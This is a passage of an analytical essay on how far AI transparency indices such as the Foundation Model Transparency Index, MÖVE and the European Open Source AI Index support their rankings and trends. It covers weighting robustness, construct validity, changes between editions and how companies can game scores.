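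The ratio of 1.8 for Anthropic and DeepSeek is lower than the sixfold weight calculated above because it comes from raising only the 17 indicators that favour DeepSeek, whereas raising whole dimensions also raises some that favour Anthropic. It is a worst case, so a lead that survives it is very safe.

Strict dominance is rare. Only ten of the 78 pairs of companies have $b = 0$. In nine of them, IBM dominates the other company, leaving only Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic that it does not dominate. In the tenth, AI21 Labs dominates Mistral.

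### Which places to report as ties

A less demanding standard lets the weights vary only within limits. If no indicator may count more than $r$ times as much as another, the worst case for the leader is a weight of 1 on each of its $a$ indicators and $r$ on each of the other company's $b$. The leader therefore stays ahead under every permitted weighting if $a > rb$. I would set $r$ at 2, since both the Global Innovation Index and MusGO, the openness ranking for music models, give some items double weight. Readers who prefer another limit can compare it with the ratios $a/b$.

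With $r = 2$, 59 of the 78 comparisons survive. By counting how many companies are certain to be above and below each one, we get a range of possible ranks:

| Company | Published rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 2 | 2–3 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 2–3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4–7 |
| Google | 5 | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 6 | 4–9 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 5–10 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 4–9 |
| Meta | 9 | 5–10 |
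| Alibaba | 10 | 8–10 |
| Mistral | 11 | 11–13 |
| Midjourney | 12= | 11–13 |
| xAI | 12= | 11–13 |

These are outer limits, and some of the ranks may be impossible to reach when the same weighting must apply to all the companies. A random simulation like the OECD's would almost certainly give narrower intervals. But the limits hold for every weighting within the rule, so they do not depend on a choice of probabilities.

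The three groups that Wan and colleagues describe all survive. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs stay above everyone else, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI stay below. Within the middle group, Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and Alibaba also stays behind Google, Amazon and DeepSeek. The other 19 comparisons should count as ties unless the reader has a particular purpose in mind:

- Writer and AI21 Labs
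- Anthropic with each of Google, Amazon and DeepSeek
- any two of Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta
- Alibaba with each of OpenAI and Meta
- any two of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI

Writer leads AI21 Labs in all four versions of the recalculated index, so calling them tied slightly understates Writer's result. A reader who cares about computing power has good reason to put Writer first, since it satisfies all nine indicators on that subject and AI21 Labs satisfies two.

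The boundary between the middle and bottom groups is also less secure than it looks. Alibaba's lead over Mistral passes the test by 15 indicators to 7, but if one of those 15 were scored wrongly, the two companies could tie under a permitted weighting. The gap at the top is much more secure, since the closest pair across it, AI21 Labs and Anthropic, has a ratio of 3.5.

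## Checking that the score measures what it claims

Recomputing an index shows how far its ranking depends on the compilers' choices, but it can't reveal a fault that every version shares. If the FMTI measured companies' willingness to fill in a questionnaire rather than their transparency, IBM would still come first under almost any weighting, and the ranking would look just as robust. This is a reasonable concern because the companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

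Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it claims to measure. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks that found it to be low overall. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence:

| Type of validity | Question | Evidence an AI index would need |
|---|---|---|
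| Content | Do the indicators cover the concept and leave out everything else? | Outside experts and users judge each indicator against a written definition |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with independent measures of the same concept? | Other instruments put the same models in a similar order |
| Discriminant | Does the score differ from measures of other things? | The score does not mainly follow company size or effort |
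| Known-groups | Does the score separate groups that are known to differ? | Models built to be fully open score above models with only open weights |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast an outcome that the concept should affect? | Outsiders replicate high-scoring models more often |

Content validity matters most for a formative index, because its indicators define the concept. A common measure is the content validity ratio, $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of judges who call an indicator essential. In the Geneva hospital workshops, the ratio would be 0.68 for the right to human review and −0.92 for the indicators on environmental impact.

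In 2023, the EleutherAI critics calculated that a developer could release its data, model and evaluation methods and still score as low as 30 on the FMTI. They also argued that writing about possible harms isn't transparency, just as a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The analogy works against an indicator that rewards general warnings, but less well against one that rewards a company for reporting what its own risk tests found, since outsiders can't learn that any other way.

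### Do the most open models come top?

On 5 December 2026, 14 entries shared first place on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with a score of 89. Eight were from Ai2 (seven OLMo models and Molmo), four were versions of K2 from the Institute of Foundation Models, and two were Apertus models from the Swiss AI Initiative. All 14 lost the same two points because their data licences require attribution. At the bottom, closed models such as OpenAI's o3 scored 6, or one point out of 18.

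This is the right result, but the test was easy to pass because the Artificial Analysis specification uses OLMo 3 as an example of the top level on five of its six components.

The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI) provides a more independent check, because its founders began grading models in 2023, before Ai2 released the first OLMo. Its August 2026 list of 123 systems ranks Apertus 2nd, OLMo 4th and K2 13th. In its launch post, Artificial Analysis contrasted full releases with four open-weight families: gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2. OSAI ranks gpt-oss 61st and DeepSeek V3.2 74th, and later versions of Kimi and MiniMax 82nd and 114th. All three fully open families therefore rank above all four open-weight families, which would happen by chance once in 35 times.

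The bottom of the list also makes sense. Lumo is last, and Dingemanse (2025) explains that Proton called the assistant open source although nothing about it was open. Crystal's placement at 111th deserves a check. It comes from LLM360, which OSAI also credits with K2 and with Amber, which is 7th. Either LLM360 released much less of Crystal than of Amber, or the entry is incomplete.

### BLOOMZ at 53 and at 85

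The first FMTI had a known-groups problem with BLOOMZ, which came out of a project devoted to transparency yet scored 53, one point below Meta's Llama 2. The EleutherAI critics rescored it at 85.

Random scoring errors can't explain a 32-point gap. The two scorers disagreed on 14.8 per cent of decisions in 2023, which implies that each was wrong about 8 per cent of the time, using the same method as for the 2025 edition above. The standard deviation of a total would then be 2.7 points, about a twelfth of the gap. The gap must come mostly from systematic differences in which documents count, how to read the rules and what to do with questions that don't apply.

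The gap therefore shows that the 2023 rules allowed two very different readings of the same release, not that 85 is correct. The critics had ties to BLOOMZ and published a corrected score for only one of the ten models. Some of their arguments, such as counting a licence as a usage policy, could also have raised Llama 2's score, so we can't tell how far BLOOMZ would have moved in the ranking.

OSAI's rankings support the critics' view on openness, with BLOOMZ 3rd and Llama 2 103rd. In a guide to the index, Dingemanse (2024) compares BLOOMZ with the later Llama 3.1. BLOOMZ came with its training code, detailed documentation of its data, a datasheet and peer-reviewed papers. Meta shared only scripts for running Llama and described the data only vaguely. But OSAI leaves out much of what the FMTI covers, such as a company's policies towards its users. To settle the right FMTI score, neutral scorers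 would have to apply both readings to all ten models.

### Why gpt-oss does well on one instrument and badly on another

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released for download in August 2025, are a good test of convergence. MÖVE's transparency score is based on 21 questions, each worth 0 to 2 points. Twenty come from the EU Code of Practice's form for documenting general-purpose models, and the other is whether the developer has signed the code. Dalerci and colleagues scored 39 models and gave Apertus 70B the highest score, 38 out of 42. The two gpt-oss models are among eight tied for third with 31, well above the average of 26.9.

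Artificial Analysis, by contrast, describes gpt-oss as having open weights and a permissive licence "but minimal disclosure otherwise". It gives the larger model full marks for its weights and their licence, and zero for access to pre-training and post-training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry likewise lists the weights, a model card and a licence that covers only the weights, but has nothing under training data, training code or datasheet.

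When two instruments produce different total scores, we can compare the answers recorded for the questions they share to tell whether the gap comes from an error or a difference in constructs. If the answers differ about the same fact at the same date, at least one is wrong. If the shared answers match but the totals don't, the instruments are measuring different things.

Artificial Analysis and OSAI agree that gpt-oss has open weights and no published training data. MÖVE's score doesn't contradict this, because MÖVE gives no points for releasing data. It scores the developer's account of how it obtained and selected the data, and its list of any other released parts and their licences. MÖVE also gives one point for partial information, whereas Artificial Analysis gives zero for general references to data without specific sources. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has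 sections on architecture, pre-training and post-training, so a developer can document every stage without releasing what went into it.

MÖVE also gives a lot of credit for facts that nearly every developer publishes. Questions about the model's identity, its architecture and how to get it are worth 20 of the 42 points. Based on the averages that Dalerci and colleagues report, models earn about 18 of these points, which is two thirds of their average total. Questions about training data and computing resources are worth 14 points, and models earn fewer than 5 of them on average.

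MÖVE and Artificial Analysis therefore score gpt-oss differently mostly because they measure different constructs. MÖVE measures how well a provider has documented a model for the EU's purposes, and Artificial Analysis measures how much of the model others can use and rebuild. The MÖVE assessors would have to have overscored gpt-oss by ten points for its correct score to be half marks.

Smaller errors could still change a model's rank. Eight models tie for 3rd place, so one that lost a single point would fall to 10th. Dalerci and colleagues used an AI agent to check the scoring, and it disagreed with the human assessors on 27.4 per cent of answers. A team member then reviewed those answers.

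### Agreement about companies and topics

Five companies with open weights appear in both the 2025 FMTI and OSAI, though not always with the same version of their model.

| Company | FMTI total | Model in the FMTI | OSAI place (of 123) | Model in OSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Granite 3.3 | 71 | Granite 4.0 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Jamba-1.6 | 87 | Jamba2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | DeepSeek-R1 |
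| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | 86 | Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen 3 | 118 | Qwen |

The rank correlation is 0.5, and a random ordering of five companies would produce a correlation at least that high 22 per cent of the time. Even a perfect correlation among five companies would be weak evidence, but IBM's position is informative because it has the highest score in the FMTI's history and is in the lower half of OSAI, behind DeepSeek. Different criteria probably explain part of this discrepancy. The FMTI gives a company the point for data access if "a third-party" has direct access to its data, while OSAI's criterion is whether the developer has made the data available.

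Both instruments ask about training code. IBM earned that point on the FMTI, so if OSAI lists Granite's training code as missing, someone should check whether the two indices scored different releases or one of the scores is wrong.

The instruments' results are more consistent on which topics are opaque. On MÖVE, models average 11.5 per cent for computing resources and energy, 48.4 per cent for training and data, and 97 per cent for architecture. Wan and colleagues also found that companies were most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models.

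The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, covers the last two of these topics. It reviews more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and rates progress on four practices, including reporting incidents and sharing information about usage. The report gives one rating to the leaders on each practice and another to the rest of the field, so we can't compare its results with company scores.

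The report finds that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. This is consistent with the FMTI's low scores for impact, but the report is more positive about usage, possibly because it is newer and credits general research that isn't about a company's flagship model. Its summary page needs a correction because it rates the rest of the field's progress on usage information as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.

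### What else the score may be tracking

Dalerci and colleagues report that developers who signed the EU's Code of Practice average 27.6 points on MÖVE and the others 26.3. But one question awards two points for signing the code. Without that question, signatories average 25.6 and the others still average 26.3, so the order reverses. They attribute the signatories' lead almost entirely to better documentation of how people may use the models, but that domain contributes only about one point to the lead, while the question about signing contributes two. Testing whether the code improves transparency requires excluding that question from the score.

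Company size may also influence scores. The EleutherAI critics called the FMTI "a mostly pay-to-win game" because a large company can hire people to write documentation. On MÖVE, large commercial developers average 27.6 points and smaller ones 25.3, a modest difference. The smaller developers include both the highest scorer, Apertus 70B, and the lowest, a version of a Mistral model that another group had fine-tuned. Groups that adapt someone else's model rarely repeat the original developer's disclosures, which lowers the smaller developers' average regardless of staff numbers. MÖVE therefore doesn't seem to measure mainly resources, though its assessors searched public sources and never asked developers to write reports.

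For the FMTI, the more serious rival explanation for differences in scores is whether a company participates by writing its own report. The team could test this by preparing a second report from public sources for each company that writes its own, then scoring both versions. If the ranking of the companies changed a lot, the total score would be measuring cooperation as well as transparency.

### Does a high score predict anything?

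An index that only counts disclosures doesn't have to predict anything, but compilers usually also say that the disclosures are useful, and that claim can be tested. Artificial Analysis describes its transparency dimension as the degree to which the public could recreate a model or reuse its methods and data. Its specification includes no evidence that outsiders recreate high-scoring models more successfully than low-scoring ones.

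A direct test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose models with high and low transparency scores but similar size and age, leaving out those that the rubric uses as examples.
2. Give independent teams the public materials, the same budget and a stage of training small enough to repeat.
3. Decide in advance what counts as success, such as coming within two percentage points of the developer's result on a set of tests.
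4. Compare the success rates, and check whether the total predicts success better than data access or training code alone.

If teams replicated 80 per cent of high-scoring models and 40 per cent of low-scoring ones, about 20 attempts in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The fourth step matters because the total includes licences, which affect what people may do with a model more than whether they can rebuild it. A single component might well predict replication better than the whole index.

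For audits, researchers could plant known flaws in several models, give auditors different amounts of documentation, and count the flaws the auditors find. For buyers, they could give some procurement teams the scores and others only the developers' documents, then see which teams choose models that meet their stated requirements. MÖVE would suit this second test because it is meant to help public bodies choose models. Dalerci and colleagues already do a similar check by comparing their estimates of energy use with actual measurements.

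### The dispute over the Worldwide Governance Indicators

Scholars of governance have argued about construct validity for much longer. The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which the World Bank publishes, rate countries on six aspects of governance, including control of corruption and the rule of law. They combine the judgements of experts, companies and households from many sources. The underlying model is reflective:

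$$y_{jk} = \alpha_k + \beta_k\,(g_j + \varepsilon_{jk})$$

Here $y_{jk}$ is source $k$'s rating of country $j$, $g_j$ is the country's true level of governance, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ adjust for the source's scale, and $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is an error with variance $\sigma_k^2$. If $g_j$ has a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE}_j = \left(1 + \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

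The compilers publish a standard error with every score, so readers can see when two countries are too close to rank. None of the AI indices publishes a comparable measure of uncertainty for its total scores.

Thomas (2010) argued that a more fundamental question than bias or comparability was whether the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) measure what they purport to measure. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), who created the indicators, replied in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”*. They said Thomas had dismissed the WGI as an "elaborate and unsupported hypothesis", and argued that construct validity is not a useful tool for judging the indicators. Even if it were, they wrote, Thomas had shown no practical harm from failing to meet its criteria.

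In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Langbein and Knack (2012) used factor and path analysis to test whether the six indicators are distinct. They concluded that all six appear to measure the same broad concept, which is a failure of discriminant validity. A country's corruption score may therefore be a poor measure of corruption in particular, even if it is a decent measure of how well people think the country is run.

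The reply to Thomas is partly persuasive, because a rough measure can be useful before anyone agrees on a definition. But it is hard to reconcile with the standard errors. Their formula assumes that the sources are noisy measurements of the same thing, which Thomas questioned. If they aren't, the standard error indicates how precisely the compilers have estimated an average, but not what that average measures.

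The formula also assumes that the sources' errors are independent. GSDRC's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project Answering the Critics* lists the objections that sources influence one another and that raters give rich or fast-growing countries too much credit, a halo effect. With ten sources and an error variance of 1 for each, the published standard error would be 0.30. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the true standard error would be about 0.56. *Measuring governance* also faults such indicators for underestimating uncertainty and paying little attention to content validity. It proposes a Bayesian model that makes the conceptual choices explicit and carries measurement error through to the conclusions.

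The World Bank still publishes the indicators but is careful about their use. In a paper on the WGI's methods, Jiang, Jain and colleagues recommend country-level studies for assessing specific reforms. Similarly, an AI index's total score can give an overview of the field, but someone checking whether a company improved its data documentation should look at the data documentation indicators.

### When Cronbach's alpha is evidence

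Langbein and Knack's question applies to the FMTI too, since its three domains have an average correlation of about 0.8. Compilers often cite such correlations as proof of quality, usually through Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_q \operatorname{Var}(x_q)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of indicators, $x_q$ is the score on indicator $q$ and $S$ is the total. We can calculate a minimum for the 2025 FMTI from the totals alone. A yes/no indicator that a share $p$ of companies satisfy has a variance of $p(1-p)$. With an average $p$ of 0.407, the 100 variances can't add up to more than 24.1, and the variance of the totals is 535, so

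$$\alpha \ge \frac{100}{99}\left(1 - \frac{24.1}{535}\right) \approx 0.96$$

Without IBM, the minimum alpha is still 0.94. This means very little here, although many researchers would call anything above 0.9 excellent. Alpha rises with the number of indicators, so an average correlation of just 0.21 between indicators gives an alpha of 0.96 with 100 indicators but 0.73 with ten.

A high alpha doesn't even show that the indicators measure a single trait. An index could have 50 indicators of openness that correlate at 0.4 with one another and 50 of corporate policy that do the same, with no correlation between the two groups. The average correlation over all pairs would be 0.20, and alpha would again be 0.96.

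Alpha is useful evidence when an index is reflective, other tests support a single trait, and the compilers want to know how much random error the total contains. If ten survey questions were all meant to measure how clear users find a model's documentation, a low alpha would mean that the questions were noisy or measured different things. Even then, a high alpha could come from a shared bias such as a halo effect. A sample of 13 companies is also too small to estimate alpha precisely, though indices of countries have more units. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) assesses both the conceptual and the statistical coherence of its 38 indicators. This is sensible because statistics alone can't establish whether an indicator belongs in the index.

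Trying to raise alpha can damage a formative index. The EleutherAI critics objected that the FMTI included several questions on the same topic, such as whether a developer had evaluated unintentional harms and whether outsiders could reproduce that evaluation. Such near-duplicates raise alpha because their answers tend to be correlated. Open weights are much less correlated with the FMTI total than energy use is, so a compiler who kept only the indicators that correlate well with the rest would be more likely to drop open weights.

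## Comparing scores across editions

The FMTI's most repeated finding is about change over time. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025 (some accounts round the last figure, 40.69, down to 40). Stanford HAI announced the 2025 result as a decline in transparency, with a brief caveat about changed criteria. But between the last two editions, the FMTI team changed nearly everything that goes into the average:

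- Indicators: 55 of the 100 are new. The team made another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and kept only 9 as they were.
- Companies: the team scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and only nine appear in both editions.
- Evidence: every developer wrote its own report in 2024, but only seven did in 2025.
- Models: all nine returning companies had a new flagship.

### The same nine companies

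The simplest correction is to compare only the nine companies that the team scored in both years. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to work out the 2024 scores of eight, and the ninth, AI21 Labs, announced its own 2024 score of 75.

| Company | Model in 2024 | Model in 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra-X | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | +16 |
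| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jamba-1.6 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | o3 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The changes add up to −55, so the average change is −6.1 points, about a third of the published fall. The rest comes from companies joining and leaving:

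| Group | Average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine returning companies in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, make the largest contribution, with an average score of 21.5. Their low scores are informative about the industry in 2025, but they can't show a decline, because nobody had scored these companies before. The five developers that dropped out had averaged 62.6.

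Even the average fall of 6 points depends heavily on individual companies. It would be 10.8 points without IBM and 2.3 without Mistral. The standard deviation of the nine changes is about 21 points, so the average describes hardly any of the companies well.

The reporting method also matters. Scores fell by an average of 1.9 points for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, and by 21 points for Anthropic and Mistral, whose 2025 reports the FMTI team prepared. The change of method can't explain all of that difference, since Mistral also replaced a downloadable flagship model with a closed one.

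The earlier rise has a similar problem. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average gain of 19 points for the eight developers scored in both 2023 and 2024. The questions and thresholds stayed the same, but the team switched to company-written reports in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14.2 points of the 2024 average to information that developers first made public during the process. Those disclosures were real gains in transparency, though developers might have made some of them earlier if asked.

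Six companies have been in all three editions. Their average went from 36 to 54 and then to 43, so it was still 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023.

### Stricter questions or less disclosure?

Changes in the questions affect even a comparison limited to the same companies. The team made many questions stricter, so a company could publish exactly as much as before and still lose points.

This clearly happened with capabilities. Developers earned 89 per cent of the points on that theme in 2024, while the nine returning companies earned 44 per cent in 2025. AI companies still tell people what their models can do, but the theme now has a narrower question about capabilities and a new one on train-test overlap, which every company failed.

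Scores for basic facts about the model show the effect of merging indicators. In 2024, six indicators covered this theme, and developers again earned 89 per cent of the points. In 2025, a single indicator required a company to disclose all the basic properties, including the model's size and architecture, so a company that kept only the size secret got nothing for the rest. The nine companies earned 39 per cent on the new theme, which also included harder questions about the model's design and running costs.

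Some changes pushed scores up instead. No developer earned the point for geographic statistics on usage in 2024, but Writer did in 2025. The relaxed rule on information held by another party may explain this. Bommasani and colleagues also say they usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point, and might stop in later editions. Stopping would change scores even on indicators whose wording stayed the same.

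We can write the change for the nine companies as the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{N_{2025} - O_{2024}}_{-6.1} = \underbrace{(N_{2025} - N_{2024})}_{\text{change in disclosure}} + \underbrace{(N_{2024} - O_{2024})}_{\text{change in rules}}$$

Here $O$ is the average score under the old rules and $N$ the average under the new ones. The published averages are $O_{2024} = 55.3$ and $N_{2025} = 49.2$, but nobody has published $N_{2024}$, the average that the companies' 2024 disclosures would have earned under the 2025 rules. If it was 53, disclosure got worse by about 4 points. If it was 45, disclosure improved by about 4 points, and the published average fell only because the rules changed. The direction of the change is uncertain because we don't know whether $N_{2024}$ was above or below 49.2.

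### Facts that companies stopped disclosing

Instead of comparing scores, we can compare what a company disclosed about the same subject in each year. Wan and colleagues give several examples of losses:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of the training data (1.2 trillion tokens), and the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training | None of these |
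| OpenAI | That Microsoft Azure provided its computing power | No provider |
| OpenAI | How staff and software detect misuse, and that it may warn, suspend or ban users | That the model can refuse some requests for images |
| Meta | Number and type of chips (16,000 Nvidia A100s) | Type of chip and total processing time, but not the number |
| Meta | Which kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 | No similar list for Llama 4 |
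| Amazon | How it labels new versions and warns customers about them | That it doesn't publish a versioning protocol, though its platform gives each model a lifecycle stage |
| Mistral | The weights of its flagship | A closed flagship |

This is the best evidence of a decline because it doesn't depend on how many points each fact was worth. It covers five of the nine companies. OpenAI's loss is particularly clear, since naming a supplier takes two words and the company had done it the year before.

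However, these are selected examples. Wan and colleagues don't publish a full count of the facts companies added and removed, and some companies clearly added a lot. IBM, for example, went from 22 of 32 upstream points to 34 of 34. Mistral's loss is also partly due to which model represents the company.

A company's score can stay the same even when it discloses less detail. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025, it gave only a rounded total and an approximate split, but it lost no points for this. Longer reports don't necessarily disclose more either. Reports have grown partly because companies now write out their refusals. Anthropic, for example, answered 27 indicators by stating that the information is proprietary.

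### What can fairly be said about the trend

At least five of the nine companies disclosed less about some important subjects in 2025 than in 2024. Meta's decline stands out because it lost points in all three domains and also stopped disclosing specific facts. IBM and Writer gained many points even though the questions were generally harder, so they probably became more transparent. The published scores don't show whether the nine companies as a group disclosed more or less, so they don't support the claim that the industry's transparency fell by 17 points.

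Most readers will have seen the figures without these qualifications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey of the field, lists the drop from 58 to 40 among its main findings on responsible AI. It correctly dates the 40 to 2025, but its section on the FMTI doesn't mention that the indicators changed. A footnote to its chart of the 2025 scores lists themes from earlier editions, such as labour and feedback, that aren't in the chart.

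The *AI Index*, published in April 2026, dates the decline to "this year", which may be why some coverage presents it as a new measurement. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* dates the score of 40 to 2026, and Analytics Drift also places the drop in "this year". A United Nations University page places the drop after two straight years of improvement, although there had been only one earlier comparison, between 2023 and 2024. A reader of these accounts could conclude that transparency had fallen again since December 2025, but they all describe the same 13 scores.

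### Linking one edition to the next

An index sometimes has to change its questions. Questions about synthetic training data and AI agents matter much more now than they did in 2023, and an index that left them out would become less useful every year. Compilers can still measure a trend if they plan for it.

The most informative method is to score one year under both versions. For the FMTI, this would supply the missing $N_{2024}$. Outsiders could try it with the published indicator-level scores and company reports, starting with the 36 indicators derived from old ones. The 55 new indicators are much harder to score in retrospect. A company's 2024 report may contain nothing about synthetic data because nobody asked, and giving it a zero would understate the 2024 score and overstate any later improvement. A better approach would be to ask companies both sets of questions in the year of the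 change. That means more work for everyone, and might put off companies that already find 100 questions too many, but the team would only need to do it when it revised the index.

A method that takes less work is to keep a fixed core of indicators and publish a separate score for it. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions to compare one year's test with the next. The nine unchanged FMTI indicators already form a small core. With nine companies, they give 81 scores per year, so changing one score moves the core average by 1.2 percentage points. A core of 30 indicators would give 270 scores, and changing one would move the average by only 0.4 points. The compilers should choose a core that represents all the main themes, because the indicators left unchanged by a revision may be unusually easy or uncontroversial. They also need to apply the same threshold every year, and could check this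 by having current scorers mark some old answers without seeing the original scores.

Compilers can also recalculate past years' scores under the new method, as the United Nations Development Programme does for the Human Development Index. As Bommasani and colleagues note, the index has changed several times, largely in response to academic criticism, and people still trust it. Each Human Development Report includes a table of trends since 1990, calculated with the current formula and the latest data. The programme advises readers to use this table instead of comparing figures from old reports, because a country's published score can change when statisticians revise their estimates, even if nothing has changed in the country.

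This works for human development because governments and international agencies keep historical statistics on life expectancy, schooling and income. An AI index has no such archive for most of its new questions, though saved copies of company websites could fill some of the gaps. The compilers would have to count only what was public at the time. For example, if a company discloses in 2026 how much energy it used in 2024, that improves its transparency in 2026 but not in 2024.

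If none of these methods is possible, the compilers should declare a break in the series. Transparency International did so in 2012, when it changed how it calculates the Corruption Perceptions Index and changed the scale from 0–10 to 0–100. It tells readers not to compare scores from before 2012 with later ones. The new scale made the break obvious, because readers can tell that a jump from 4.5 to 45 reflects a change of scale. The FMTI kept its 0–100 scale and its 100 indicators, so the old and new scores look comparable.

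A chart with a gap between 2024 and 2025 would have given readers a similar warning. Declaring a break doesn't recover the trend across the gap, but a new one can start from 2025. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's required summaries of training data to make companies more transparent from the next edition on. They can test this only if they keep the same data indicators and method of gathering evidence, and compare the same companies.

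## What happens when companies aim for the score

A higher score can mean that a company has become more transparent, or only that it has learned how to earn points. The second problem is usually called Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Goodhart was writing about monetary economics, Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

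David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide the law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. For an AI index, they would look roughly like this:

- Regressional: the score is an imperfect sign of the goal, so some of the companies at the top are there because their scores flatter them.
- Extremal: the score tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Going from 30 points to 50 may take real disclosures, while going from 90 to 95 may only take careful wording.
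- Causal: companies that disclose their energy use have much higher FMTI totals than the rest, but a company that published its energy use tomorrow would gain one point and might disclose nothing else.
- Adversarial: a company works out what earns points and does that instead of what the compilers wanted.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which chasing the measure eventually does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that the strong form is more likely when the gap is occasionally very large.

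Goodhart's law applies a little differently to a formative index such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which defines transparency by its 100 indicators. A company that satisfies more of them is more transparent by definition, whatever its motives. A company games such an index when it earns a point without telling the public what the indicator was meant to reveal, or when it offsets the point by disclosing less about something the index doesn't cover.

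### Six ways to aim for the score

| What a company can do | Example | Evidence from AI indices |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose what is cheap | Name the computing provider but not the energy used | Documented pattern, unknown motive |
| Write to the rubric | Copy the form of the sample answers | Documented |
| Choose the model | Put forward the best-documented model | Companies had a say, but only possible that they used it this way |
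| Stop at the threshold | Publish just over a trillion tokens of training data | Only possible |
| Decline to take part | Refuse to write a report | Documented |
| Press the raters | Offer or withhold business | Only possible, though documented for a country index |

A simple model explains the first of these. Suppose one point is worth $v$ to a company, and disclosing fact $q$ costs it $c_q$ in work, lost secrecy and legal risk. The company discloses the fact if

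$$c_q < v$$

As the index becomes more prominent, $v$ rises and the company discloses the next easiest fact, whether or not it is useful. The useful facts will often come last, because companies tend to guard facts that other people could use.

The FMTI's nine indicators on computing power fit this model. Wan and colleagues call the computing provider especially easy to disclose, and nine of the 13 companies named theirs. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI satisfied that indicator but none of the other eight. All six established technology firms named themselves as the provider. On the other eight indicators they averaged 18.8 per cent, with nearly all of their points coming from IBM, while the start-ups averaged 21.4 per cent. But this doesn't show that any company was aiming for the score, since a company might well mention its own data centres anyway.

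IBM's answers are the clearest case of writing to the rubric. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* includes what seems to be the sample answer on web crawling, which begins "Our web crawler is named A". IBM's answer uses the same sentence to name CCBot, the crawler for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The content is still real, and anyone can look up how to block CCBot. IBM also earned the point on customer data by stating that it doesn't train on prompts from its business platform. The link in that answer contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, so whoever wrote the answer probably found the page with the chatbot. Well-formed answers are now very easy to produce, so their form is poor evidence of effort.

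A company's score could depend heavily on which model is assessed. IBM disclosed a total cost of about 10 million dollars for its model, including 2 million for the final pre-training run. It is much easier to be frank about a model of that size than about one that cost a hundred times as much. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclose least about the models that probably used the most computing power. Still, the team asks companies for their flagship model, judged by spending, capability and influence on society. At least one company, Google, could easily have gained a point with its downloadable Gemma models, but the team scored it on the closed Gemini 2.5.

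Companies may also stop trying to raise their total score once it reaches a certain level. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The scores are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that similar companies withhold the same kinds of information.

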